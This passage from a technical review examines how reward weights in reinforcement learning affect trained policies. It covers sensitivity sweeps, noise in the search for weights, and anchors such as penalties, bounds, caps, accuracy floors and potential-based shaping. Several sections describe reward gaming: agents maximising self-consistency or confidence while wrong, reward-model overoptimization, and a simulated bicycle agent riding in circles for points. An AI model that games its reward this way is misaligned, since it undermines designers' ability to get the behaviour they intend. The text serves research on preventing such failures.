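| Weights (consistency, correctness, completeness, understanding) | MathVista | MMMU |
|---|---|---|
| Default: 0.30, 0.40, 0.15, 0.15 | 72.03% | 63.15% |
| Equal: 0.25 each | 71.43% | 62.48% |
| Mostly correctness: 0.10, 0.70, 0.10, 0.10 | 71.33% | 62.30% |
| Mostly structure: 0.40, 0.15, 0.30, 0.15 | 70.53% | 61.44% |

The spreads are 1.5 and 1.7 points. All four settings beat ordinary answering by at least 4.5 points, so using the method matters more than how it weights the checks.

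Putting 70 per cent of the weight on correctness did worse than equal weights, but this is weak evidence against emphasising correctness. The gap on MathVista is 0.1 points, or one question in a thousand, and Meng and colleagues say that the comparison does not show concentrated weights to be harmful in general. The correctness check also relies on the verifier's judgement, since the true answer is not available when the model is in use. In an audit of 400 cases, that judgement matched the reference judgement 91 per cent of the time. Removing the check lowered scores by about 1.8 points on two other tests, more than removing any of the other three checks.

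### A bonus that hardly matters and a penalty that does

The same reward can be insensitive to one weight and very sensitive to another. Selder, Kristensson and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction*, trained more than 500 policies to control a simulated human arm with 26 muscles. In their main test of sensitivity, the arm faces four coloured buttons and has four seconds to press the one whose colour appears on a display. The reward is

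r = w_bonus·bonus − w_distance·distance − w_effort·effort

The bonus is 1 for pressing the right button, the distance is measured from the fingertip to that button, and the effort term penalises things like strong muscle commands and jerky movement.

Without an effort term, the arm succeeded in 100 per cent of trials at every bonus weight tested from 0.5 to 100, a 200-fold range. At 0.25, agents typically moved close to the button but failed to press it, so the threshold for success seems to lie between 0.25 and 0.5. Varying the distance weight from 0.1 to 10 also made little difference without an effort term.

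The effort weight behaved differently when Selder and colleagues varied it from 0.05 to 20, with the bonus weight at 8 and the distance weight at 1. Success began to fall at weights of about 2 or more, depending on how they measured effort. Above 10, agents trained with three of the four effort measures could no longer do the task, though one could still press the nearest button and no others. Success was least sensitive to the weight under the fourth measure, which penalises only the squared muscle commands.

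Effort is an internal signal as defined here, because a computer can calculate it from the arm's own commands and movements. It is also easy to keep low without doing the task. An arm that hangs still uses very little effort, just as an agent that always gives the same answer is perfectly self-consistent. Once the effort weight is high enough, staying still scores higher than pressing the button.

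The plateau for the bonus does not carry over to every task. When the fingertip had to follow a moving target, it could collect the bonus at every step it spent inside the target. Bonus weights from 0.125 to 1 worked well there, but a weight of 8 made tracking worse. Selder and colleagues suspect this is because the bonus was given repeatedly. A bonus of 1 collected 200 times in an episode can add as much to the total as a single bonus of 200, so the weight alone is a poor measure of the bonus's influence.

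### When no set of weights is best

Sometimes the weights clearly affect the results, but the best choice depends on which outcome matters most. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Collision-Aware Leader–Follower Formation Control*, Romaniuk and Budnik (2026) trained a simulated wheeled robot to stay one metre behind a moving leader. The reward consists of weighted penalties for four things: distance from the correct position, coming within half a metre of the leader, large wheel commands, and not facing the leader.

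The study compared seven sets of weights over ten test episodes each. A set that changed the penalty for wheel commands gave the most accurate following, with an average error of 0.331 metres. Two sets with a heavier safety penalty had no collisions and broke the distance limit only 0.5 per cent of the time. The set with more weight on staying in position produced the steadiest rewards during training and the smoothest wheel commands, but also the most collisions, so choosing by either of those measures would have meant choosing the least safe set.

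Romaniuk and Budnik also warn against comparing the total rewards of robots trained with different weights, as a self-scored search does, because each set of weights adds up the penalties differently.

### What separates flat cases from steep ones

These are the measured effects side by side:

| Study | What changed | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues, tool use | Share of correctness, 33% to 78% | 1.1 to 2.5 points, depending on the test |
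| Meng and colleagues, image questions | Weight of the correctness check, 0.15 to 0.70 | 1.5 to 1.7 points |
| Selder and colleagues, pressing buttons | Bonus weight, 0.5 to 100, without effort term | None on success |
| Selder and colleagues, pressing buttons | Effort weight, 0.05 to 20 | From success to failure with three of four effort measures |
| Romaniuk and Budnik, following a leader | Seven sets of four weights | Different winners for accuracy and safety |

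Whether the reward parts conflict explains most of the difference. The arm has to approach the button to press it, so distance and bonus largely favour the same behaviour. The three parts in MENTOR mostly agree too, because a model that chooses sensible tools and calls them correctly is more likely to get the right answer. The effort part of the arm's reward conflicts with the others because it penalises every movement. Following the leader closely conflicts with keeping a safe distance when the leader turns suddenly.

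A sweep can also miss sensitivity that lies outside its range. In the tool-use sweep, correctness always had at least a third of the weight, so the sweep doesn't show what happens when correctness has little or no weight, which is where a self-scored search could end up. Choi and colleagues did remove the correctness reward in a separate test, and the results were worse than with all three parts. Similarly, the three-policy agent would look completely insensitive in a sweep from 0.75 to 0.95, although its accuracy drops at 0.71.

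A result can look insensitive to a weight because the measurement has reached its limit. Success at pressing buttons cannot rise above 100 per cent, but the bonus weight still affected how long training took.

The influence of a reward term can also change while its weight stays fixed. *MAT-Agent* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) uses four learning agents to choose settings such as the learning rate while an image classifier trains. The agents share a reward that adds the change in validation accuracy to scores for stability and speed of convergence, then subtracts a penalty for settings that are unstable or need a lot of computation. The stability score is high when the training loss fluctuates little. Near the end of training, accuracy has nearly stopped improving, so its term approaches zero, while a steady loss still earns a high stability score. The balance of the reward therefore shifts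 towards an internal signal. This will change the agents' choices only if some settings are noticeably more stable than others.

None of the sweeps above includes a reward for confidence or self-consistency. The closest evidence is the equal mixture of rewards for self-certainty and correct answers described earlier, which reduced accuracy only slightly. A single mixture is not enough to locate the end of a plateau.

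### Can a search scored on true accuracy still choose badly?

It can, because a search sees only a measurement of accuracy. Suppose a search tests policies A and B on 100 separate questions each. Their true accuracies are 0.80 and 0.70, and the measured gap between them has a standard error of

√(0.80·0.20/100 + 0.70·0.30/100) ≈ 0.061

Under the usual normal approximation, B looks better than A about 5 per cent of the time. This rises to about 21 per cent with 25 questions each and falls to about 0.05 per cent with 400.

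Giving both policies the same questions helps, because a hard set then lowers both scores. Suppose A alone is right on 15 per cent of questions and B alone on 5 per cent. With 100 shared questions, B now scores higher only about 1 per cent of the time.

A gap of 10 points is large compared with most gaps in the sweeps. A search would need about 8,800 separate questions for each policy to tell a true accuracy of 0.80 from 0.79 with the same 5 per cent risk of error. Much smaller tests cannot reliably rank settings that differ by one point.

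### The winner of many trials looks better than it is

Testing more candidates can make picking B over A by mistake either more or less likely. Suppose the search has found A once and B ten times, with 100 fresh questions per trial. B has ten chances to get a lucky score, and the best of the ten beats A about 27 per cent of the time. But if nine trials produced A and twelve produced B, roughly what 30 evenly spaced values of w would give, B wins only about 1 per cent of the time, because the wide plateau gives A many chances too. With several reward weights to tune, the good region may be a much smaller part of the space, and a search could easily sample it only once.

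In the second case, the best recorded accuracy averages about 0.86, although A's true accuracy is only 0.80. The search has chosen correctly, but the recorded figure overstates how well the policy will do, and only a held-out external test can correct this.

The leader-following robot shows how unreliable a short test can be. The weights that gave an average error of 0.331 metres over ten episodes gave 1.353 metres over 480. Luck in choosing the best of seven may explain part of the difference, but an error four times as large probably has other causes too. The longer test covered 16 paths, and ten episodes can include at most ten of them. These weights were still more accurate than the safety-oriented set in the longer test, as they had been in the short one.

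Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) call a related problem "overtuning" in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*. A search overtunes when it replaces its current best setting with one that scores better in validation but does worse on new data. Formally, overtuning is the test error of the current best setting minus the lowest test error of any setting that has been the current best so far. If a search moves from a setting with a test error of 0.20 to one with 0.23 because the second scored better in validation, its overtuning is 0.03.

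They reanalysed a large collection of earlier tuning experiments and found that the effect was usually mild but occasionally severe. In about 10 per cent of cases, the search finished with a setting that did worse on new data than the default or the first one it had tried. The experiments tuned ordinary prediction models, not reward weights. The effect could well be worse in reinforcement learning, because training itself gives such variable results.

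### Lucky seeds and unlucky algorithms

More test questions reduce the uncertainty about one trained policy's performance, but not the variation between random seeds. Romaniuk and Budnik ran a shortened version of their training three times with the same weights and different random seeds. The final errors were 1.73, 1.73 and 2.00 metres. A search that ran each candidate once could mistake a difference of this size for an effect of the weights.

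In *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (2023), Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu found that the settings that look best can depend strongly on the seeds used for tuning. They recommended testing the chosen settings on seeds that the search has not seen. The same precaution makes sense for reward weights, because testing on new questions alone would only evaluate the one policy that happened to train well.

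When some weights give more variable results than others, the search can take this into account. *Risk-averse Heteroscedastic Bayesian Optimization* (2021), by Makarova and colleagues, does so by giving each candidate the score

mean(w) − α·variance(w)

where α sets how much the designers dislike variation. The method does not know the variance in advance, so it evaluates candidates repeatedly and estimates the variance along with the mean. Suppose one set of weights has an average accuracy of 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.10 between seeds, and another has 0.78 with 0.02. Their variances are 0.01 and 0.0004, so the second wins if α is above about 2.1. That may be a good bargain for a system that will train only once. If the results are normally distributed, the first set has a 16 per cent chance of producing a policy below 0.70, and for the second set the chance is negligible.

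This kind of search protects against weights that work only some of the time, but it needs several training runs for each candidate, so it can try fewer candidates on a fixed budget. It also cannot correct an outer score that measures the wrong thing. It may make that problem worse, because an agent that reliably gives the same wrong answer has very little variation in its self-consistency.

Weights can also suit one learning algorithm and not another. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) showed that a hand-made reward that worked well with the algorithm and settings used to design it could do badly with others. They then observed experts designing rewards by trial and error and found the same kind of overfitting. They studied people, not Bayesian optimisation, but an automatic search also tests its rewards with one algorithm at a time. The risk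 of overfitting and the interaction Dierkes and colleagues found between weights and hyperparameters are both reasons to repeat the search after any major change to training.

### Can agreement with good judgements replace training?

Since training runs are expensive, a search may try to reject poor weights before it trains anything. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, do this for a racing game. A language model writes several reward functions, each a weighted sum of simpler parts. The system compares them with a collection of earlier judgements, each of which says which of two stretches of driving was better. If a reward function agrees with P out of N judgements, its alignment coefficient is

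(2P − N)/N

The coefficient is 1 when all pairs agree, 0 when half agree and −1 when none agree. Only the functions with the highest coefficients go on to training.

A coefficient close to 1 does not guarantee good behaviour. For the three-policy agent, the weighted reward at w = 0.5 ranks the policies B, A, C, while the ranking by accuracy is A, B, C, so the two differ only on the order of A and B. If 49 of 50 collected judgements compare A or B with the much worse C, and one compares A with B, this reward agrees with 49 of them and gets a coefficient of 0.96. Training with it still produces B rather than the more accurate A.

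The coefficient counts every pair equally, whereas the goal of training is to find the single best policy. Early in a search, most comparisons may involve poor agents, in which case they contain little information about how good agents differ. The filter is useful for removing rewards that are plainly wrong, but much less useful for choosing between two that look right.

The Gran Turismo system trains drivers on the surviving rewards. A model that can interpret video then compares the drivers in pairs, and a person comments on the best one before the next round. The system has no numerical outer score, so its choice of weights depends on how well the video model evaluates racing.

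### Why short trials favour signals that pay early

Noise makes a search choose the wrong weights some of the time, but stopping trials early can make it do so every time, however many questions it uses to measure accuracy. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, training with self-certainty as the reward was ahead of training with the answer key after 10 updates but behind it by the end of the run.

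Internal signals probably have such an early advantage because the algorithm can learn from them from the start. GRPO, the algorithm in many of the language-model experiments above, learns from differences in reward between responses to the same question. If a model is right only 5 per cent of the time and gives eight responses to each question, all eight are wrong on about 66 per cent of questions. An external reward for correct answers then scores them equally, and the model learns nothing from those questions. Confidence differs at least a little between almost any two responses, so a confidence reward provides a learning signal on nearly every question. Once the model is right half the time, the eight responses are all right or all wrong on fewer than 1 per cent of questions. The external signal has then lost most of its disadvantage, but a search with short trials may already have rejected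 it.

Some external signals also give rewards early. One example is the distance between the fingertip and the button, which was indispensable in most of the arm's tasks. Agents that received only the bonus succeeded in fewer than a quarter of the button trials. Frequent rewards can therefore be useful, but a short trial measures how quickly a signal helps, and the fastest signal may not lead to the best final policy.

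The arm experiments also show that the weight can affect training speed without changing the final result. With bonus weights of 8, 50 and 100, training converged after 12, 17 and 24 million steps respectively. All three eventually gave perfect success, but a search that stopped at 15 million steps would probably have preferred the weight of 8. In this case that preference would have been harmless, and even useful, since the weight of 8 reached the same success with less training.

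In the Gran Turismo experiments, Ma and colleagues chose between drivers after 300 epochs (blocks of training), although a full run takes more than 1,500 and lasts about ten days. They acknowledge that the drivers had probably not converged by then, but considered them good enough to compare. The search still found rewards whose fully trained drivers were competitive with GT Sophy, a champion-level racing agent. Short trials can therefore work well, but a reward whose advantage appeared only after 600 epochs would have had little chance of being selected.

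One compromise is to use short trials only to draw up a shortlist. Thirty trials at a fifth of full length use as much compute as six full runs. Retraining the best five at full length would bring the total to eleven, compared with thirty if every trial ran at full length. This corrects the ranking of those five, but weights that produce slow early progress may still miss the shortlist. To make this less likely, designers can reserve a place or two for weights that put most of the total on the external signal, whatever their early scores.

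## How can penalties, bounds and constraints keep the weights anchored?

Designers can anchor reward weights by tying them to values they already trust, or by requiring the trained policy to reach a given measured accuracy. The accuracy requirement is more dependable, because weights that look safe can still produce a bad policy, but checking it requires external results, which may be scarce. Other methods limit the internal reward by capping it, changing its form or using it for only part of training.

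None of the studies below tests an anchor on a self-scored Bayesian search. Most adjust the weights during a single training run, and several report a gain for a whole method without testing its anchor separately.

### How strong does a penalty have to be?

The simplest anchor is the penalty introduced earlier, which grows with the distance from the trusted weights. If the designers of the three-policy agent trust an accuracy weight of w = 0.8, a self-scored search maximises

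J*(w) − λ·(w − 0.8)²

The two ends of the range score

0.98 − 0.64·λ at w = 0 and 0.80 − 0.04·λ at w = 1

These are equal when 0.18 = 0.60·λ, so the threshold is λ = 0.3. At λ = 0.31 the search selects w = 1, which gives policy A and 80 per cent accuracy. At λ = 0.29 it selects w = 0, as it would without a penalty, and accuracy is 40 per cent. The selected weight jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold because J* is convex and is highest at the ends. Above λ = 0.5 the best weight is inside the range, at w = 0.8 + 0.1/λ, and the policy is still A.

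The threshold depends on the scale of the internal signal. Self-consistency cannot exceed 1, so designers can estimate how large a penalty they need. Self-certainty has no upper limit and averaged about 60 in one of the runs described earlier. A penalty with λ = 1 would subtract only 0.64 at w = 0, which is small compared with a signal of that size.

A system that tunes itself repeatedly also has to keep the penalty centred on the original weights. Suppose the trusted weight is 0.6, which gives policy B, and λ = 2. If the centre stays at 0.6, the search settles at 0.5625. If each round instead treats the previous round's result as the trusted value, the weight falls by 0.0375 a round for six rounds, and in the seventh the search jumps to policy C. This can happen because each round penalises only the distance from the previous round's weight, rather than the total distance from 0.6.

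### Penalties in a walking robot and a flying lesson

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Humanoid Robot Locomotion Control*, used a penalty of this kind to train a humanoid robot to walk. They began with a hand-made reward, a weighted sum of terms for things like balance, speed and joint safety. An outer loop then trained a neural network to supply a better reward. The outer score was

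(return under the hand-made reward) − λ·(1 − cos(A_new, A_old))

Here A_new and A_old are the advantages under the learned and the hand-made reward, respectively. An advantage is how much better an action is than the policy's average in that situation. The cosine is 1 if the two sets of advantages point in the same direction, and falls as their directions diverge.

They tried three starting values of λ, each of which shrank during training:

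| Starting λ | Reward after 1,000 steps | Best reward |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 47.1 | 124.0 |
| 10 | 68.8 | 122.3 |
| 20 | 103.6 | 123.6 |

A stronger penalty made early training much faster but hardly changed the final result. One likely reason is that the first term already anchors the search. It scores each new reward by the return its policy earns under the old reward, so a new reward cannot raise the score just by being easier to satisfy. Lu and colleagues report no run with λ = 0, which would show how much the penalty adds. The trained robot used about 12 per cent less energy than one trained on the hand-made reward, and it crossed the terrain without falling in 90 per cent of real-world trials. The method is related to weight tuning but differs in that it learns a whole reward function rather than a few weights.

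Yuh and Jain (2026), in *A Personalized and Adaptive Intelligent Tutoring System for Psychomotor Learning*, did penalise changes in the weights themselves. Their system teaches people to land a simulated drone. It has three goals: to match the learner's confidence to their performance, to keep their workload appropriate, and to improve their skill. After every ten trials it measures how far each goal is from being met, V_i, and computes target weights proportional to exp(κ·V_i), so the most neglected goal gets the most weight. The new weights α minimise

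KL(α ‖ target) + β·KL(α ‖ prior)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The exact minimum is a compromise in which each weight is proportional to target^(1/(1+β)) · prior^(β/(1+β)). Take target weights of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 and a prior with three equal weights. With β = 1, the largest weight comes out at 0.68. With β = 0.01, the value in the study, it is 0.897, so the penalty has almost no effect. Yuh and Jain chose a small β deliberately, so that the weights could adapt quickly.

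The targets may also have been extreme. Confidence, workload and performance all run from 0 to 100, and the formulas square the gaps between them. With κ = 0.25, a gap of 12 points gets about 60,000 times the target weight of a gap of 10. If Yuh and Jain applied the formula as printed, even β = 1 would still have given the larger gap almost all the weight.

Forty people took part, and the system's main priority changed between phases for 16 of them. Those 16 averaged 814 points out of 1,000 at the end, above the 750 that indicates a safe landing. But everyone received adaptive weights, and Yuh and Jain acknowledge that they cannot tell whether a changed priority helped. The study therefore provides no evidence for or against the penalty.

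Its confidence goal is more instructive. The loss is (confidence − performance)², which penalises confidence that exceeds performance. If the three-policy agent's internal signal were −(self-consistency − accuracy)², policy C would score −0.336, compared with −0.040 for A and −0.023 for B. The agent would no longer gain by becoming more consistent while it was wrong, but measuring this signal requires the true answers.

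### Priors inside the Bayesian search

Bayesian optimisation can also take the designers' beliefs into account when it chooses the next trial. Hvarfner, Stoll and colleagues (2022) do this in *πBO*, which multiplies the acquisition function by a prior π(w), a function that is high where the designers expect to find good settings:

EI(w) · π(w)^(β/n)

The exponent shrinks as the number of trials n grows, so the prior has less influence. If β = 10 and the designers consider w = 0.8 ten times as likely to be best as w = 0, then at trial 10 a candidate at w = 0 needs ten times the expected improvement of one at 0.8 to be chosen. At trial 30 it needs 2.2 times, and at trial 100 only 1.26 times.

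Hvarfner and colleagues prove that even a misleading prior does not change how fast the search converges in the long run. On one deep-learning task, good priors let the search reach a given accuracy 12.5 times faster than established Bayesian methods. Those experiments tuned training settings, not reward weights.

The prior affects which weights the search tries, but not how it scores them. In a self-scored search, a single trial at w = 0 would score 0.98 and be selected, however unlikely the designers thought that weight was. A prior can therefore make the search more efficient if the outer score is good, but it only delays failure if the outer score is bad.

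### Bounds and gradual updates

Another way to anchor the weights is to limit each one to a range. *JudgePanel* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines such limits with small, repeated updates. It trains a 14-billion-parameter language model to decide which of two answers is better by writing out a discussion between several imagined judges. The model's reward has four parts: a correct verdict, useful discussion, efficiency and the right format.

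Every five training steps, the system compares the average of each part with a fixed target. If the average falls short by δ, the weight moves towards w·(1 + 0.5·δ). If the average is above target, δ is negative and the weight moves towards w·(1 + 0.1·δ), a much smaller change. The system clips this result to the permitted range and then mixes it with the old weight:

new weight = 0.3·(old weight) + 0.7·(clipped result)

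For example, the verdict weight starts at 5 and its target is 0.95. If the average verdict reward is 0.75, then δ = 0.20, the clipped result is 5.5 and the new weight is 5.35. One update raises the weight by 7 per cent, but if the shortfall persisted, ten updates would take it almost to its upper limit of 10. The moving average smooths the changes but doesn't limit the final weight, so the bounds are necessary.

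The verdict weight must stay between 3 and 10, and the other three between 1 and 4. Correct verdicts therefore always have at least 20 per cent (3/15) of the total weight. Two of the other parts also depend partly on correctness. For example, if the imagined judges agree from the start, the discussion reward is 1 when they are right and 0 when they are wrong.

Adaptive weights raised accuracy from 89.7 to 91.3 per cent on RewardBench and from 85.0 to 87.5 per cent on RM-Bench, two tests of automated judges. Qian and colleagues compared them only with fixed weights, so the contribution of the bounds is unknown.

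This update rule moves weight to the part furthest below its target, whereas a self-scored search favours the part with the highest score. The rule can still favour an internal signal if that signal's target is too high. Suppose the three-policy agent starts with policy A, a 4 to 1 ratio of accuracy weight to self-consistency weight, and targets of 0.95 for accuracy and 0.85 for self-consistency. A's self-consistency of 0.60 is further below its target than A's accuracy is, so the self-consistency weight grows faster. Without bounds, the ratio would fall below 2.5 to 1 after 15 updates, and training would switch to the less accurate policy B. Self-consistency would then be on target and accuracy would not, so the rule would move weight back to accuracy. The ratio would hover around the switching point, and training would never reach policy C. A bound that kept the ratio above 2.5 to 1 would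 prevent the switch to B, but the designers would have to know that the switch happens there.

### Capping the internal reward

A cap can also apply to the reward for each individual answer. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ICPO*, add a bonus based on how probable the model found its own answer, and limit the bonus by the external reward for that answer:

R = E + ω·min(S, |E|/2)

E is the external reward, S is the uncapped bonus and ω is the bonus's weight. A correct answer in the right format earns E = 1, and a wrong answer in the right format earns 0.1. With ω = 1, the bonus can add at most 0.5 to the correct answer's reward and 0.05 to the wrong answer's, so it cannot lift a wrong answer above a correct one.

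Unlike the confidence rewards described earlier, the bonus favours answers to which the model gave lower probability, because S is larger for them. Wang and colleagues want the model to learn from correct answers that it underrates. In one of their examples, the least probable of five answers was wrong but had the largest uncapped bonus, 0.574. The cap cut this to 0.05, while a correct answer kept its full bonus of 0.414.

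A 7B model trained with the method averaged 57.2 per cent accuracy on four general tests, compared with 54.7 per cent when trained with GRPO on the external reward alone. On three sets of mathematics problems, the average rose from 49.7 to 51.9 per cent.

The cap doesn't limit the bonus's influence when every answer in a group earns the same external reward. The algorithm standardises rewards within each group, so the bonus alone then determines which answers training reinforces. For example, if four wrong answers earn 0.15 and a fifth earns 0.12, standardisation turns these rewards into +0.5 and −2, even though they differ by only 0.03. Wang and colleagues regard this as an advantage, since the model can still learn from such groups. If the internal signal is harmful, however, the cap would offer no protection on questions the model always gets wrong. Designers could prevent this by skipping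 groups with equal external rewards, or by standardising the external reward first and adding the capped bonus afterwards.

A cap tied to the external reward also depends on that reward being right. Wang and colleagues warn that if the external rewards are completely wrong, their method encourages the wrong answers and suppresses the right ones.

### A floor on accuracy

Designers can constrain the resulting policy instead of the weights by setting a floor c and accepting only weights that produce an accuracy of at least c. With c = 0.75, even a self-scored search has to choose policy A. With c = 0.65, policy B is also acceptable, and the search selects w ≈ 0.30, where B scores 0.805, over w = 1, where A scores 0.80. Because a search may let accuracy fall all the way to the floor, designers should set the floor at the accuracy they want, not the lowest they could tolerate.

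Constrained Bayesian optimisation builds the floor into the choice of trials. Gardner, Kusner and colleagues (2014), in *Bayesian Optimization with Inequality Constraints*, fit a second surrogate to the constrained quantity, here accuracy, and multiply expected improvement by the probability that a candidate meets the constraint:

EI(w) · P(accuracy(w) ≥ c)

Suppose c = 0.75. A candidate with an estimated accuracy of 0.78 and a standard deviation of 0.04 keeps 77 per cent of its expected improvement. One with an estimate of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.05 keeps practically none, however high its self-consistency. A candidate in an unexplored region might have an estimate of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.20, and would keep 23 per cent, so the search will sometimes try weights that break the constraint. This does little harm in a laboratory, but it could matter in a system that tries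 out new weights while people are using it.

An accuracy floor is also only as reliable as the measurement of accuracy. With 100 test questions, policy B, whose true accuracy is 0.70, passes a floor of 0.75 about 16 per cent of the time. If ten trials produce B, there is about an 83 per cent chance that at least one passes. Designers can require a margin above the floor or repeat the test on new questions before accepting the result.

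If accuracy is available to enforce a floor, it is often better to use it as the outer score instead. A floor is useful when designers also want something else, such as lower cost, but only if accuracy stays high enough.

### How a multiplier acts as a weight

Inner training can enforce a floor too. If J_E is the expected external return and J_I the expected internal return, the problem is

maximise J_I(π) subject to J_E(π) ≥ c

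The standard approach introduces a multiplier α, which is never negative, and trains the policy to maximise

J_I(π) + α·(J_E(π) − c)

The term α·c is the same for every policy, so this amounts to an ordinary weighted reward with weight 1 on the internal signal and α on the external one. Dividing by the total gives the external signal a weight of α/(1 + α). The multiplier then adjusts after each round of training, with step size η:

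α ← max(0, α + η·(c − J_E(π)))

Designers set a minimum accuracy, and the algorithm finds the weight on accuracy needed to reach it. The algorithm raises the weight while accuracy is below the minimum and lowers it once accuracy is above the minimum.

With the three-policy agent, a floor of 0.75, η = 1 and a starting value of α = 0, training first produces C. Its accuracy is 0.35 below the floor, so α rises to 0.35 and then to 0.70, where training switches to B. B is only 0.05 below the floor, so α needs another 36 rounds to reach 2.5, where A and B tie. Training then alternates between the two. An equal mix of them has an average accuracy of exactly 0.75, but no single policy has that accuracy, and the agent spends most of the early rounds below the floor. A larger step would be faster, but α would overshoot by more.

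### When curiosity does worse than no curiosity

*Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) applies such a multiplier to curiosity, an internal reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. Designers rarely know what level of performance to demand, so the constraint compares two policies. The policy trained on a mixture of task reward and curiosity has to earn as much task reward as the best policy trained on task reward alone.

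In the resulting objective, the task reward has weight 1 + α and curiosity keeps its original weight. Since α cannot be negative, the task reward's weight never falls below its original value. α rises when the mixed policy does worse than the other policy on the task. When the mixed policy does better, α falls and curiosity's relative weight increases.

Chen and colleagues use a small navigation game to show how curiosity can hurt an agent's performance. The agent earns a point for every step it spends at a location at the top of the map, while objects in a corridor at the bottom change position in every episode and so always look new. Over five random seeds, an agent with a fixed mixture of rewards did worse than one with no curiosity, because the objects distracted it. The constrained agent did better than both. Its multiplier fell at first, which gave curiosity more influence, and rose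 after the agent began to collect task reward, between 0.5 and 1 million frames.

The same contrast appears in Atari games. Curiosity helps greatly in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where points are rare, but hurts in *James Bond*. The constrained method matched the better approach in both games, and Chen and colleagues report consistent gains across 61 games.

The best possible task return is unknown, so the method uses the return of the task-only policy it is currently training instead. If that policy is poor, the constraint is easy to meet and gives little protection. The two policies learn from each other's experience, which reduces the data needed but assumes that they behave similarly. The method also needs a task reward. Games supply one automatically, even if points are rare, but a deployed agent may have none.

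### Limits on how far each reward should rise

A constraint can also stop training from pushing a signal too far. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) uses constraints this way when training a dialogue model on a combination of two imperfect measures of quality. Each measure was useful up to some level, called a proxy point in the paper, and beyond it the evaluation score fell even as the measure kept rising. That point depended on both measures together, so examining each one separately could give the wrong limit.

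One method uses a separate multiplier to hold each measure near its proxy point. The multiplier grows while the measure is below that point and shrinks once the measure is above it, so the balance between the measures changes during training. For the three-policy agent, a limit of 0.70 on self-consistency would exclude policies B and C.

External results are needed only to find such a limit, not to apply it. Moskovitz and colleagues located the proxy points within a single training run by searching for the thresholds that gave the best evaluation score. Their evaluation score was an automatic measure, so the limits are only as good as that measure. A limit may also become outdated as the agent improves, since a more accurate agent would normally be more consistent as well.

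### Rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

For one special form of reward, the weight does not affect which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) identified it in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designers choose a function Φ, called a potential, that gives every state s a number. When the agent moves from s to s′, it earns an extra

F(s, s′) = γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

If the potential is minus the distance to a goal and γ = 1, moving one metre closer earns 1 point and moving back loses it, so going round in a circle earns nothing overall. Ng and colleagues mention an agent that learned to ride a simulated bicycle in circles because it earned points for riding towards its goal but lost none for riding away.

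Over a whole episode the extra rewards cancel:

Σ_t γ^t·[γ·Φ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t)] = −Φ(s_0)

provided that the potential at the end of the episode is zero. Only the potential of the starting state is left, and the agent cannot influence that. A weight of 2 or 100 multiplies a constant, so the order of the policies does not change.

The guarantee holds only if the potential depends only on the state, the discount factor is the same as in the return, and the external reward keeps a positive weight. If the weights have to sum to 1 and a search gives all the weight to the extra reward, every policy from a given start earns the same total, so training does not favour accuracy. The guarantee also covers only the best policy. Real training may stop short of it, and a large weight on the extra reward can still slow learning or lead to a worse policy.

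Ordinary confidence rewards are not potential-based, because a confident response earns a higher total than a hesitant one. A designer could define a potential as the model's confidence in its answer at each point in the text and reward the changes. But the potential would have to return to a fixed value at the end, so every response to a question would earn the same extra total. Algorithms that assign credit step by step could still use these rewards, but the rewards would cancel out in the form of GRPO that compares total rewards within a group.

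### Changing the internal weight on a schedule

If an internal reward does affect which policy is best, designers can remove it before training ends. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents*, give this reason for the schedule in their method, Self-Guide. Before each action, a language-model agent judges whether its last step was positive, neutral or negative. The judgement guides the next action and can also earn a reward of +0.1, 0 or −0.1. The total is

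R = (task reward) + λ·(sum of the step rewards)

For the first 40 training steps λ is 0, so the agent uses its judgements but receives no reward for them. λ rises to 1 by step 50, stays there until step 70 and returns towards 0 by step 80.

Wang and colleagues tested the schedule with a 1.7B model on an online shopping task:

| Use of the internal reward | Success rate |
|---|---|
| At full weight from the start | 39.7% |
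| Never (judgements guide actions only) | 49.2% |
| Introduced at step 40, never removed | 53.2% |
| Introduced at step 40, later removed | 56.3% |

Introducing the reward at step 15 or 25 was also worse than waiting until step 40. When the reward is introduced seems to matter more than removing it, although the 3.1-point difference is consistent with a lasting internal reward doing some harm.

The weight on ICPO's bonus also rises and then falls. Wang and colleagues compared this schedule with two simpler ones. It gave 57.2 per cent on general tests and 51.9 per cent on mathematics, while raising the weight and leaving it there gave 56.4 and 50.6 per cent, and keeping it constant gave 55.4 and 49.5 per cent.

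A schedule limits how long the internal reward acts but not how large it is. In one of Self-Guide's household tasks, where an episode can last 50 steps, an agent that rated every step as positive but failed would earn 5 points with the internal reward at full weight. An agent that succeeded in ten steps with the same ratings would earn only 2. The agents do not seem to have exploited this, since success kept improving in the reported runs, but the internal reward was at full weight for only 20 training steps. If an internal reward ruined the policy before the schedule removed that reward, the last phase might not restore it. Accuracy fell to zero in the worst runs described earlier, and GRPO cannot learn from the external reward when every answer receives the same one.

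### What does each anchor need?

The choice depends largely on what designers have available:

| Anchor | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for leaving trusted weights | Good starting weights and a large enough λ | Fails suddenly below a threshold |
| Prior in the Bayesian search | A belief about where good weights lie | Does not correct a bad outer score |
| Bounds on the weights | Limits that exclude bad policies | The search may settle at a bad limit |
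| Cap tied to the external reward | An external result for each answer | Standardisation can undo it |
| Floor on accuracy | Regular external measurements | Noise lets bad policies pass |
| Limit on an internal signal | An external evaluation to set the limit | Can become outdated |
| Potential-based reward | A suitable function of the state | Cannot reward confidence as such |
| Schedule | An external reward in the final phase | May remove the reward too late |

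Several of these methods work well together. For example, bounds take almost no compute to apply at every update, and an occasional floor test can show whether they are set in the wrong place.

### Do anchors preserve bad starting weights?

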